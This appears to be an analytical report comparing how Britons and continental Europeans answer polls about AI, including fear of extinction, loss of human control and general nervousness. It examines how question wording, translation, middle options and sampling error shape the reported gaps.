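The British figures for worry about data are 69% and 77%, and the EU figure is 39%, but the survey questions differed, so the gap doesn't show that Britons worry much more than other Europeans. Someone who worries that a company will misuse their data but still uses its chatbot would tick the British answer and not the European one.

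Even two British surveys differ widely on job losses, which 45% of respondents picked as a worry in the tracker and 63% in DSIT's survey. Some of that gap may be a rise in concern between 2023 and 2026, but DSIT let people pick any number of answers, while the tracker allowed only three. It isn't possible to separate the two effects.

The table reliably shows which subjects officials thought worth asking about. Privacy and jobs are on nearly every list. Loss of control is on two British lists, and no list mentions extinction.

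### Do officials ask about their own concerns?

The questions seem to reflect the work of the office that pays for the survey. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had the job of encouraging "trustworthy innovation", and a minister introduced its 2023 results by explaining the need for "justified trust" in AI. Much of its tracker survey is about how far people trust various organisations with their data.

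In a 2023 experiment, for example, the tracker's respondents chose between pairs of imaginary uses of AI. Each use came with a risk, such as stolen personal information, bias against certain groups, or confusion about who is responsible for a mistake. Half of the respondents saw only the risk, while the other half also saw a safeguard against it. The purpose of an AI system explained over 60% of people's choices and its risks about 24%, and most risks mattered less once a safeguard was attached. This is a sensible way to find out which safeguards reassure people, but it doesn't work for risks like human extinction, which an official can't answer with a reassuring sentence.

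EU surveys follow the same pattern. Eurobarometer's *The Digital Decade 2025* (2025) has chapters on the protection of minors, on geo-blocking (websites turning away customers from other countries), and on whether people know that their fundamental rights also apply online. The EU has made laws or declarations in all these areas. In *European Business Cycle Indicators* (2026), the European Commission's economists studied what consumers thought of AI in terms of productivity, the quality of work and job security. The education survey kept to education, and the Parliament's list of worries was mostly about political communication.

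Each EU office asks about its own field. If the questions reflected what Europeans cared about most, we would expect the offices to ask roughly the same ones. This suggests that extinction is absent from these surveys because of how the EU divides up its work, and that we can learn very little about the public from its absence.

Officials choose the questions, but some of the British results were still awkward for them. People who write AI policy have often focused on biased AI, yet only 14% of the public put it among the greatest risks in 2023, less than half the share that chose loss of control. The government also wanted Britons to be enthusiastic about AI, but by the ONS measure they have become less so.

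The August 2023 tracker also suggests that official surveys don't simply echo the government of the day. By that summer, Rishi Sunak had responded publicly to warnings about extinction, and his government was preparing a summit on extreme risks. A tracker that closely followed his agenda would probably have included a question on extinction, but this one had only a single answer option on loss of control, in a long questionnaire about data, chatbots and trust. The officials who ran the tracker seem to have influenced it more than the prime minister did, perhaps because they wanted to repeat questions from earlier waves.

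### Support for rules and for European AI

Official surveys in Britain and the EU have both asked about regulating AI, and most respondents supported it. In the Digital Decade survey, 80% of EU citizens wanted careful regulation of AI to ensure safety, even if developers faced some constraints, while 15% preferred as few restrictions as possible, even at some risk to safety. In Britain, DSIT found that 80% agreed that legislation was needed to make AI systems safer, including 59% who strongly agreed.

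The match is partly a coincidence, because the questions work differently. Eurobarometer's interviewers offered two opposing statements and mentioned a drawback of each, so people had to consider a drawback of rules. DSIT gave a single statement in favour of legislation, with no drawback, and people tend to agree with such statements. But DSIT also let people answer "neither agree nor disagree", which probably lowered its figure. These differences push the figures in opposite directions, so the two results don't show which public is keener on rules.

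Neither question shows what people want the rules to prevent. "Safety" could mean protection from a faulty medical device, a deepfake or the end of the world. On DSIT's more specific statements, 78% supported legislation to make AI development more transparent, and 71% each supported legislation to reduce bias and to stop AI from replacing jobs. The questionnaire had no statement about keeping advanced AI under human control, even though an earlier question listed uncontrollable AI as a concern.

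The PADAI tracker asked people to choose up to three areas where governments most needed to manage AI carefully. In 2024 the top answers were healthcare (29%), the military (26%) and banks and finance (25%), almost the same as the year before. Some of those who chose the military may have been thinking of autonomous weapons or nuclear war. But healthcare, the top answer, was also among the areas where people expected AI to do the most good, so the answers seem to reflect how much an area matters to people as well as how dangerous they think AI would be there.

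The Digital Decade survey found that 74% of EU citizens wanted support for EU companies to develop AI tools under European ownership and control. Woman Digital's *Digital Decade 2026* (2026) reports a similar result for digital services in general, with 85% wanting the EU to prioritise investment in services that Europeans develop and control. DSIT's questionnaire contains nothing about British-owned AI.

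That enthusiasm weakens when people would have to pay more. Although 82% wanted the EU to depend less on foreign technology, only 58% would switch to a European provider at slightly higher cost. That is still a majority, which suggests that many people meant what they said. But the drop suggests that the highest figures in these surveys include many people who would not pay more for what they support, and the same could be true of support for regulation.

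The British and EU surveys use the word "control" in different senses. DSIT's list of concerns includes the fear that no human could control AI, whereas the complaint in the Eurobarometer results is that foreign companies control it. A European-owned AI system could be just as hard to control as an American one, so support for European AI shouldn't count as evidence for or against fear of catastrophe.

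### Rights rather than extinction?

The Eurobarometer results suggest that Europeans care about their rights, but they can't show whether Europeans also worry about extinction, because the surveys didn't list it as an answer. The share choosing extinction would have been zero whether 1% or 50% of Europeans were afraid of it.

If officials had left "humans losing control over AI" off the British tracker's 2023 list of risks, the third most popular answer would have disappeared, and some of the people who chose it would have picked another risk, raising those figures. The published results would have shown a public worried about jobs and creativity, with no sign of concern about catastrophe, even though people's opinions would have been the same.

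DSIT's list of concerns has a space where people could write in extinction, but few people use such a space when they are given a long list. A low number of written answers about extinction would therefore be weak evidence that people weren't worried about it.

The first half of the claim has better support, though less than it seems. Large majorities of EU citizens agree that online manipulation is a threat and that children need more protection, but it is easy to agree that something is a problem when you don't have to rank it against anything else. EU citizens have also become more confident that their digital rights are well protected, with 51% thinking so in 2026, up from 44% a year earlier, according to HTN.

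People in Britain share the continent's concern about privacy and fake content. Very large numbers of Britons express it whenever an official survey raises the subject, and 88% told DSIT that they were concerned about harmful AI-generated content. Such answers therefore can't show that people on the continent, unlike Britons, care about rights rather than extinction.

The EU could fill the gap quite cheaply by adding one question to its general survey, on whether AI could end the human race. It already asks people in the United Kingdom many of that survey's questions. In the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026), for example, 74% of UK respondents said their national economy was in a bad state, compared with 60% in the EU. The extra question would allow the same comparison of views on extinction, with figures for all 27 member states.

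## Do Britons fear extinction more when all are asked the same question?

Britons don't clearly fear extinction more than continental Europeans when pollsters ask both the same question. On YouGov's list question, the least and most worried of nine countries are only seven points apart. On direct questions, the French seem about as worried as Americans, and the Germans less so. Britons may be a few points more fearful than the average continental European, but the evidence doesn't show exactly how they compare.

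### Nine countries, one list

In August 2025 YouGov asked people in nine countries to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. In each country, 9% to 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence" and 53% to 65% chose nuclear war.

English, Posthofen and colleagues give averages for the nine countries. The American column comes from the US part of the survey, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

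| Threat | Average of nine countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 61% | 55% |
| Climate change | 40% | 34% |
| A pandemic | 30% | 26% |
| The bees dying out | 14% | 11% |
| Robots / AI | 13% | 16% |

The United States was therefore at the top of the range for AI, possibly tied with other countries. Neither YouGov's article nor the paper by English and colleagues gives a separate figure for Britain or any continental country, so Britain could be anywhere from 9% to 16%.

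The average narrows this down a little. Britons would be most fearful relative to the continent if Britain, Canada and Australia were all at 16%, the top of the range. The five continental countries would then average about 10.6%, roughly five points below Britain. Britons would be least fearful by comparison if all three countries were at 9%, the bottom of the range. The continental average would then be about 14.8%, nearly six points above Britain. Rounding could widen either gap by about a point.

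The first extreme is more plausible, because people in the four English-speaking countries gave similar answers to many of the survey's questions about AI in general. Even at that extreme, about one in six Britons would have chosen AI, compared with one in nine people on the continent. That difference is noticeable, but large majorities in both places would not have chosen AI.

English and colleagues conclude from the 13% average that publics "seem unlikely to consider it an existential threat". This goes too far, because the list only ranks the threats against each other.

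The survey also provides a later British figure. In mid-2023, 17% of Britons chose AI from the list, and two years later at most 16% did. By this measure, fear of extinction from AI had evidently stopped growing in Britain and may have fallen. ChatGPT grew from about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to around 700 million in September 2025, according to English and colleagues, but more contact with AI didn't lead more Britons to rank it among the top causes of extinction.

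### How large must a gap be?

A poll of 1,000 people gives a slightly different result each time, even if nobody changes their mind. For a random sample, the standard error of a percentage is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n is the number of people. With a share of 13% and 1,000 people, that comes to 1.06 percentage points.

A comparison between two countries includes sampling error from both. The standard error of the difference is therefore 1.06 times the square root of 2, or 1.5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% threshold of 2.9 points. If two countries had the same level of fear, their results would differ by more than 2.9 points only about one time in twenty.

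Weighting raises the threshold. In the American poll, some respondents counted a twentieth as much as the average respondent and others five times as much, and the weights had a standard deviation of 0.851 around a mean of one. A common approximation multiplies the variance by one plus the square of that standard deviation, or 1.72 here, which increases the margin of error by about 31%. This is consistent with YouGov's reported margin of 3.8 points, compared with 2.9 for a simple random sample of 1,128 people. If samples in other countries needed equally heavy weighting, the threshold for two samples of 1,000 would be 3.9 points.

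Larger samples lower the threshold again. YouGov's *Eurotrack Survey Results* (2025) reports a regular poll in Britain and the same five continental countries. In August 2025, the poll had 2,192 respondents in Britain, 2,316 in Germany and about 1,000 in each of the other four countries. The table shows what the thresholds would be if samples of those sizes were asked the extinction question.

| Comparison, with shares near 13% | Simple random samples | Weighted as heavily as the American poll |
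|---|---|---|
| Two countries with 1,000 people each | 2.9 points | 3.9 points |
| Britain (2,192) and France (1,002) | 2.5 points | 3.3 points |
| Britain (2,192) and Germany (2,316) | 2.0 points | 2.6 points |
| Britain and the average of the five continental countries | 1.7 points | 2.2 points |

By this standard, a British share of 14% and a French share of 12% would not be evidence of a real difference in how the panels answered. A British share of 16% against a continental average of 11% would almost certainly reflect one.

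The seven-point range is probably too wide to be due to chance alone. If the true share were 13% everywhere, nine samples of 1,000 with the heavier weighting would typically span about four points, and would span more than six only about one time in twenty. So some of the nine publics do seem to differ, but this doesn't show that Britain is one of the high ones. These formulas also assume random selection, which an opt-in panel doesn't have.

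### The extinction warning, put to nine publics in 2023

YouGov's poll came almost two years after the Bletchley summit. The best survey of both British and continental opinion at the time of the summit is the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which the British government paid for. Between 9 and 13 October 2023, the polling company Deltapoll interviewed about 1,100 adults online in each of nine countries: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, the United States, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

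In one question, Deltapoll asked whether people agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The wording came almost word for word from the Center for AI Safety's statement that spring. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country.

The Centre's summary identifies only the countries with the highest and lowest agreement, South Korea and Germany. British agreement was therefore between 0 and 16 points higher than German agreement. For samples of this size and shares near one half, a difference must exceed about four points to be distinguishable from sampling error, or a little over five with heavy weighting. The gap between Germany and South Korea is well above that, but the summary does not show whether agreement in Britain was higher or lower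 than in France or Italy.

People can agree with the statement without quite fearing extinction, since they can want governments to reduce a risk they think is tiny. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may also have made people more likely to agree, because few would want to seem relaxed about those threats.

Many people took no side. If 40% of Germans agreed and at most 13% disagreed, at least 47% must have chosen a middle option or said they didn't know. Even in South Korea the figure must have been at least 31%. Five months after the statement made headlines, much of the public had no firm opinion on it, so Germany's low score doesn't mean that Germans rejected the warning.

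The same survey suggests that a country's view of extinction can't be safely inferred from its general view of AI. In South Korea, where agreement was highest, people who thought AI had more benefits than risks outnumbered those who thought the opposite. In Germany, where agreement was lowest, more people thought the risks were greater.

### As worried in France as in America

In a September 2026 poll for the news outlet Politico, the London polling company Public First asked more directly how great a risk there was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the American results, from 2,064 adults interviewed between 13 and 15 September. Of these, 17% called this outcome "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, for a total of 63%.

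The company also asked the question in Europe. Loupia (2026) reported in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*, an article for the French technology site Clubic, that 62.3% of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Of the six Western countries in the poll, only Germany and Spain had clearly lower shares.

The French and American figures are less than a point apart, well within the American poll's margin of error of 2.2 points. This similarity is the strongest evidence that fear of extinction from AI is not confined to the English-speaking world. France had no Bletchley summit, and its government has mostly talked about AI as an industry to build. Yet a majority of French respondents said AI posed a real risk of destroying humanity.

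If Britain was among the six, which seems likely because the company is based in London, its share was about the same as the French share or higher. Either result would put Britons ahead of Germans and Spaniards, but only a British share well above 62% would set them apart from the French.

"At least a moderate risk" is a low threshold, but still a meaningful one. The share of Americans who chose one of the two stronger answers, 37%, is a better estimate of how many were seriously alarmed. Comparing the stronger answers in France and Britain would be more informative than comparing the headline figures, because people in one country may tend to choose the mildest answer that expresses worry, which would raise the total even if few of them were very afraid.

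The interviews in the United States also began five days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the warnings that followed it. If those warnings got more coverage in some countries than in others, part of the difference between France and Germany could reflect that fortnight's news. However, Germany also had the lowest agreement of nine countries in October 2023, when a different company asked a different question. Two results, three years apart, make it more likely that Germans really are less inclined to worry about extinction by AI, but there is only one result for Spain.

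### Loss of human control

Several shared surveys include questions about people losing control of AI. This is a broader worry than extinction, and more people tend to report it.

In the October 2023 survey, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found that more than half of respondents in nearly every country were worried about humans losing control of AI. The same was true of AI-assisted cyberattacks and of AI helping to design biological weapons. So worry about catastrophe wasn't peculiar to Britain when the summit opened. The survey suggests that the French and Italian publics, for example, were also worried about losing control of AI.

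In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over the risks of AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Samples of that size would reveal a smaller British lead, of three or four points when about 60% of people give the same answer. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers for all five countries together, because the foundation was looking for types of people who might respond to a campaign in any country. Only 31% of the combined sample were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

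Trippenbach and colleagues also say that about 60% of people in various polls are concerned about loss of control, a share that has held steady. They add that the public considers catastrophic risks from AI unlikely. Neither statement is about differences between the five countries.

Public First ran a larger survey in 2026 of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Britain, France, Germany and Poland. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the most common fears included loss of human control, job losses, and misuse by criminals or other bad actors. Many respondents described scenarios where AI "takes control". Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

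These descriptions suggest that people brought up the idea of AI taking control in their own words, but they come from the survey as a whole, not from individual countries. The national differences that GZERO Media reports are about general mood, specifically whether AI will make society better or worse. On that question, France was slightly more negative than Britain.

The research group Ready Research has collected 1,785 poll questions about AI from 50 countries and sorted them by subject. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* includes two groups that cover ten countries each:

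| Subject | Questions | Polling organisations | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or catastrophic risk | 13 | 3 | 49.2% |
| Superintelligence and loss of control | 12 | 3 | 61.6% |

The collection's overview doesn't name the polls behind these averages. Deltapoll's survey is the most likely source for nine of the ten countries, since it asked about both subjects in nine countries. If so, the two groups mostly repeat evidence from October 2023 and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

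The averages support the modest conclusion that loss of control worries more people than extinction does, but they are of little use for comparing countries. In another group of Ready Research questions, about how people perceive the risk of extinction, the average is only 28.2%. When wording alone can move the average by 20 points, an average across differently worded questions would hide any gap between Britain and France.

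### Could the list hide a gap?

The list question may be a poor way to find differences between countries, because the percentages it produces are small. About 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk when asked directly in September 2026, and 16% had chosen AI from the list a year earlier, roughly a quarter as many. If the same ratio held everywhere, two countries at 63% and 48% on the direct question would be at 16% and 12% on the list. The 15-point gap would shrink to four points, which barely passes the threshold for two samples of 1,000. The ratio won't be the same everywhere, but gaps will tend to shrink in this way.

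Asking people to choose from a list can even reverse the gap between two groups. In August 2025, YouGov found that 18% of Americans who had voted for Donald Trump chose AI from the list, compared with 14% of those who had voted for Kamala Harris. On Politico's direct question in September 2026, more Harris voters (70%) than Trump voters (60%) saw at least a moderate risk. Climate change probably explains much of the reversal, because far more Harris voters than Trump voters used one of their choices on it.

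Part of the reversal may be a real change in opinion during the intervening year. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to its direct concern question in 2023 and 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and slipped from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If most of the rise among liberals came after August 2025, the list may have been roughly right at the time. The 2023 and 2026 figures don't show when the rise happened.

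Respondents could choose up to three threats, so concern about other threats may also lower AI's share more in some countries than in others. The United States, for instance, had the highest share choosing AI and below-average shares choosing nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. But many people don't use all three choices, so the effect is probably small.

So far, the direct questions don't show a large British lead that the list missed. They do suggest a gap between France and Germany, which the list could easily have shrunk to a few points. The best test would be for YouGov to ask its own direct question about concern in Britain and on the continent in the same week, with the same wording. YouGov has asked it repeatedly in the United States since 2023, and those results already show how much change a list might miss.

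### Translation and answering habits

"Robots / artificial intelligence" has an obvious equivalent in every language in YouGov's survey, but "concerned" is harder to translate. In English it covers everything from mild interest to real anxiety, while the French *inquiet* is closer to "worried" and *concerné* usually means "affected". If the translator chose *inquiet*, the stronger word, the French figure would probably be lower, and Britons could appear more fearful than the French even if they were not.

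Translation is a less convincing explanation for the low German results. Deltapoll and Public First worded their questions differently and presumably translated them separately, so both companies would have needed to make the German version sound more alarming, or harder to agree with, than the French one. That's possible, but a real difference between the German and French publics is a simpler explanation.

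People in some countries also give definite answers more readily than people in others. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries by the polling company Mandate. Asked about the merits of AI, between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. In YouGov's nine-country survey, English and colleagues found that 15% of Germans but 32% of Danes were unsure whether AI had been good or bad for their democracy.

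Such habits can produce a gap on their own. If 10% of Britons and 30% of Danes answered "don't know" to the extinction list, and 15% of those who did answer in each country chose AI, the published shares would be 13.5% in Britain and 10.5% in Denmark. The three-point lead would come entirely from the difference in "don't know" answers. Pollsters could check for this by also reporting the share among people who gave an answer.

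A habit of agreeing with survey statements has the opposite effect and can make a public look more afraid than it is. The World Economic Forum (2023) reported an Ipsos survey of 34 countries in which 27% of people thought a rogue AI program could cause problems around the world that year. The figures were much higher in India, Indonesia and China. Yet India was among the countries most optimistic about AI's effect on society in Public First's 2026 survey. Indians may well expect both great benefits and serious trouble from AI, or they may be more likely to agree with any statement a pollster reads out.

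Within Europe, people's tendency to agree with statements is probably a smaller problem than their reluctance to answer. It would also affect the three questions differently, because Deltapoll asked people whether they agreed with a statement, Politico asked them to choose a level of risk, and YouGov asked them to pick causes from a list. If Britons showed much more fear than the French and Germans on all three, translation or national answering habits could not easily explain it. The available French and German results already diverge, so any British lead over "Europe" would depend heavily on which Europeans the pollster asked.

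## Are Britons more negative about AI in general?

Britons are more negative about AI than the average continental European, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the question. It is about 17 points when Ipsos asks whether AI products make people nervous, about ten when YouGov asks whether the risks outweigh the benefits, and only a point or two when Pew asks whether people are more concerned or more excited. The French are often about as negative as the British. Italy looks much calmer than Britain in some polls and much more worried in others.

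### Nervousness and excitement

For its 2026 AI Monitor, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April. The table shows the share who agreed that AI products made them nervous, made them excited, or had more benefits than drawbacks, alongside the 2023 figures.

| Country | Nervous: 2023 | 2026 | Excited: 2023 | 2026 | More benefits than drawbacks: 2023 | 2026 |
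|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 65% | 62% | 42% | 29% | 46% | 38% |
| Spain | 51% | 52% | 50% | 47% | 50% | 54% |
| France | 52% | 49% | 36% | 33% | 37% | 38% |
| Netherlands | 50% | 47% | 42% | 34% | 43% | 38% |
| Italy | 50% | 45% | 50% | 47% | 55% | 53% |
| Germany | 46% | 41% | 43% | 37% | 42% | 37% |
| Poland | 38% | 37% | 50% | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Average of the six continental countries | 48% | 45% | 45% | 40% | 46% | 45% |

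Britons were more nervous about AI than people in any of the six continental countries, by 10 points (Spain) to 25 points (Poland). The samples averaged about 735 people, so chance alone could produce a gap of five or six points between two countries, but not a gap of ten. Britons were also the least excited, though the French and the Dutch were close enough that chance could explain the difference.

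Ipsos asks about nervousness and excitement separately, so people can report both. In India, 63% were nervous and 79% were excited. High nervousness therefore doesn't mean that a public is hostile to AI, but Britain combines it with very little excitement.

The British lead in nervousness about AI was 17 points in both 2023 and 2026. The gap is easiest to overstate in 2025, when 61% of Britons were nervous, against 40% to 52% in the six continental countries. Ipsos notes that nervousness has risen in every country since the first wave in 2022, but that nearly all of the rise came in the first year, when ChatGPT spread.

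Excitement has changed more. Britons were three points less excited than the continental average in 2023 and 11 points less excited in 2026. Between 2023 and 2025, British excitement fell from 42% to 37%, while French and German excitement rose slightly. British excitement fell another eight points in the following year, but that drop wasn't unique to Britain, since excitement also fell by eight points in Germany and seven in France.

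Britons, however, hold similar views to their nearest neighbours on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. In 2023 they were more likely than the French, Germans or Dutch to see more benefits. They have since lost that lead, but in 2026 the share of Britons who disagreed that AI products had more benefits was 41%, the same as in France and slightly lower than in Germany (44%) and the Netherlands (48%). Spaniards, Italians and Poles were more positive than all four.

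Britons are much more nervous about AI than Germans, yet no less convinced that it does more good than harm. One possible explanation for this oddity is the word "nervous". Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) groups Britain with the other "anxious anglophone countries". Between 62% and 67% of people were nervous in Britain, Ireland, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, while the highest continental figure was 57%, in Sweden. Excitement varied much more across the same six countries, from 26% in Canada to 43% in Ireland.

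That tight cluster could reflect a shared mood in English-speaking countries. It could also arise because "nervous" is easier to agree with in English, where it covers mild unease, while the nearest words in French and German suggest someone edgy or agitated. If so, the 17-point gap overstates the real difference, though it's hard to say by how much.

### Good or bad for society?

YouGov's questions depend less on a single emotional word. In August 2025, YouGov asked people in nine countries how they felt about AI overall. About 38% of Britons were negative and 25% positive, while in Spain 21% were negative and 37% positive. YouGov also asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Later in 2025, it asked people in a partly different set of countries what effect AI was having on society and would have on the economy. English and colleagues report the answers about society and the economy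 as net scores, meaning the share of positive answers minus the share of negative ones.

| Country | Benefits outweigh risks | Risks outweigh benefits | Effect on society (net) | Effect on the economy (net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 28% | 31% | −23 | −10 |
| France | 31% | 27% | −13 | −14 |
| Germany | 35% | 24% | −5 | +5 |
| Italy | 36% | 22% | +3 | +5 |
| Spain | 49% | 18% | +20 | +18 |
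| Denmark | 42% | 14% | – | – |
| Netherlands | – | – | +2 | +10 |
| Poland | – | – | +1 | +10 |
| Romania | – | – | +17 | +12 |

On average, 21% of people in the five continental countries thought the risks outweighed the benefits, ten points fewer than in Britain. The gap in views of AI's effect on society is only slightly larger. Britain's net score differs from the average of the seven continental countries by 27 points, but a person who switches from a positive answer to a negative one lowers a net score by two people's worth, so this corresponds to a gap of roughly 13 or 14 points on each side.

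YouGov also asked about AI's effect in 17 areas of life, and the English-speaking publics tended to be more negative in all of them, though the gap varied by area. In Britain, 57% thought AI had been bad for news and the media, compared with 51% in Germany. Britain and France had the same net score (−20) for AI's effect on the running of government. People in all nine countries, including Britain, thought AI had been good for healthcare.

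Mandate's nine-country survey found a gap of similar size in 2026. According to Social Europe, 46% of Britons and 50% of Americans said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% across seven continental countries. The samples must have averaged around 1,500 people, so sampling error can't explain the 11-point difference between Britain and the continental average.

Undecided people could account for some of the gap. Neutral and "don't know" answers averaged 44% in five of the continental countries, leaving 56% who took a side. If 35% of all respondents there called AI's effects negative, that would be about 62% of those who took a side. If only a quarter of Britons were undecided, the British figure of 46% would be about 61% of those who took a side, and the entire gap would come from more Britons having made up their minds. Social Europe's article similarly describes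 the contrast as one between publics that have and haven't formed a view.

This doesn't explain YouGov's results. When YouGov asked about risks and benefits, 59% of Britons took a side, as did 58% of the French, 59% of Germans and 58% of Italians. Of those, 53% of Britons thought the risks were greater, compared with 47% in France, 41% in Germany and 38% in Italy. So at least part of the British gap is a real difference in which side people take.

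British opinion has probably become more negative since YouGov's poll. In an early release from its Global Trends survey, published on 11 September 2026, Ipsos (2026) found that 35% of Britons thought AI was having a positive impact on the world and 49% disagreed. A year earlier, 42% thought so and 41% disagreed. Britain was the third least positive country in the study.

In the same survey, 62% of Britons feared that technological progress was "destroying our lives", the highest figure since Ipsos first asked the question in 1997 and about double the share in 2013. That statement covers all technology, so people might have been thinking of smartphones or social media as much as AI. But the increase suggests that gloom about AI is part of a wider change that began years before ChatGPT.

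### Italy and Sweden change places

Pew's results fit the idea of a gloomy Britain less well. Its question about concern and excitement, which it asked in early 2025, also let people answer that they felt both equally. Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) gives these figures for the ten European countries:

| Country | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
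|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 50% | 37% | 12% |
| Greece | 47% | 39% | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% |
| Spain | 39% | 38% | 19% |
| Poland | 37% | 42% | 15% |
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% |
| Netherlands | 34% | 48% | 16% |
| Hungary | 33% | 47% | 18% |
| Sweden | 31% | 45% | 22% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% |

Britain is only two points above the 37% average for the nine continental countries. British respondents were clearly more concerned than Germans and clearly less concerned than Italians. With samples averaging about 1,180 people, the four-point difference between Britain and France could be due to chance.

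Ipsos' 2025 survey ranked several countries quite differently from Pew's survey that year. In Ipsos' survey, 44% of Italians were nervous, one of the lowest figures in Europe, while Sweden and Hungary had the highest on the continent (55%). In Pew's, Italy had the most concern in Europe and Sweden nearly the least. Across the eight continental countries in both surveys, the rankings are, if anything, reversed, with a rank correlation of about −0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings, and −1 exactly reversed ones). Eight countries are too few to show that the reversal is real, but the surveys don't agree about which continental publics are most worried. Britain ranked near the top in both, above all eight countries in Ipsos' survey and level with Spain behind only Italy and Greece in Pew's.

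Part of the reason may be how the two pollsters reach people. Pew Research Center interviewed Europeans by telephone, while Ipsos used online panels and excluded people aged 75 and over. Pew found that older people were more concerned than younger ones in 18 of the 25 countries, that people with less education were generally more concerned, and that people who are online almost constantly were more likely to be excited. An online panel will tend to miss some of the most worried people, and more of them in countries where many older people rarely use the internet.

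But the people online surveys miss probably can't explain the whole Italian discrepancy. Suppose an online survey misses 15% of Italians, and 75% of them are mainly concerned, compared with 46% of everyone else. Even with these generous assumptions, including them would raise the national figure only from 46% to about 50%. Italy would need to move by far more than four points to go from well below Britain to well above it.

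The two polls also asked about different things. Pew asked about the "increased use" of AI in daily life, and Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI. Someone could enjoy a translation app and still dislike the idea of AI being used at their doctor's, their bank and their children's school. If many Italians feel this way, both results could be right.

### What happens without a middle answer?

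In another survey, for Google, Ipsos (2026) gave people no neutral option. Between 22 September and 10 October 2025, it interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries and asked whether they were excited about AI's possibilities, mostly excited, mostly concerned about its risks, or concerned. The next table combines the last two answers and compares them with Pew's results.

| Country | Mainly concerned, with a middle option (Pew) | Mainly concerned, without one (Ipsos for Google) |
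|---|---|---|
| France | 35% | 57% |
| Britain | 39% | 55% |
| Spain | 39% | 54% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% |
| Italy | 50% | 50% |
| Poland | 37% | 44% |

The British lead over Germany shrinks from ten points to two, and France overtakes Britain. More than half of Germans had chosen Pew's middle answer, and many such people seem to lean towards concern if they have to choose. The surveys also differ in method and date, so the middle option can't explain all of the change. Still, a public that likes the middle answer will look more worried in polls that leave it out. Dreksler and colleagues' review found that many people hold positive and negative feelings about AI at once, and such people are the most likely to change their answers when the options change.

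Britons seem fairly positive about AI on other questions in the Google survey. Asked to choose up to three emotions about AI in five years' time, 30% of Britons chose "optimistic", about the same as in Spain (31%) and more than in France (24%) or Germany (25%). "Distrusting" was chosen by 26% of Britons, compared with 48% of the French, 41% of Germans and 28% of Spaniards. In Britain, 64% thought society as a whole was likely to benefit from AI, while the continental figures ranged from 62% in Germany and Italy to 71% in Poland.

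Translation has probably distorted some of these answers. From a list of emotions, 4% of Germans chose "excited", against 20% in both Britain and France. Yet when the same Germans chose between excitement and concern, 12% chose excitement, about the same as in the other two countries. The German word on the list probably explains the difference, since the usual dictionary translation, *aufgeregt*, can also mean agitated. With "distrusting", the problem may be the English word, which is awkward, whereas the French *méfiant* is an everyday word.

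Google's involvement could also matter. Before the question about concern, people answered a series of questions about how they used AI, for instance to learn something new or save time, which may have made them think of its practical benefits. But Ipsos asked the questions in the same order everywhere, so there's no obvious reason this would make Britons in particular look more positive.

### France, Poland and the size of the gap

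The French are sometimes more negative about AI than the British, most clearly about its effect on the economy. YouGov's net score for that effect was −14 in France and −10 in Britain. In the 2026 AI Monitor, Ipsos found that 37% of French people and 32% of Britons expected AI to make their country's economy worse, while about a fifth of each expected an improvement. Both differences are small, but two companies found them using different wording. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that Public First's 2026 survey also found the French slightly more negative than Britons about AI's effect on society, with Germans next.

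Spain is the most positive large country by YouGov's measures. Its net score for AI's effect on society is 33 points above France's, while France's is only ten points above Britain's. Spain and France differ this much even though both are in the EU and subject to the same AI Act, so it makes little sense to speak of a single continental view.

For the same reason, the result can depend on which countries are included. In Pew's survey, Britons are two points more concerned than the continental average. Without Italy and Greece, the gap grows to five points, but compared only with Italy, Greece and Spain, Britons are about six points *less* concerned. Simple averages also give Denmark the same weight as Germany, which has about 14 times as many people.

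A fairer comparison across pollsters uses only France, Germany, Italy and Spain, since country figures for all four are available from each of these surveys:

| Survey and negative answer | Britain | France | Germany | Italy | Spain | Average of the four | British lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos AI Monitor, 2026: AI products make me nervous | 62% | 49% | 41% | 45% | 52% | 47% | 15 points |
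| YouGov, August 2025: risks outweigh benefits | 31% | 27% | 24% | 22% | 18% | 23% | 8 points |
| Ipsos AI Monitor, 2026: disagree that benefits are greater | 41% | 41% | 44% | 38% | 33% | 39% | 2 points |
| Ipsos for Google, 2025: mainly concerned | 55% | 57% | 53% | 50% | 54% | 54% | 1 to 2 points |
| Pew, 2025: more concerned than excited | 39% | 35% | 29% | 50% | 39% | 38% | 1 point |

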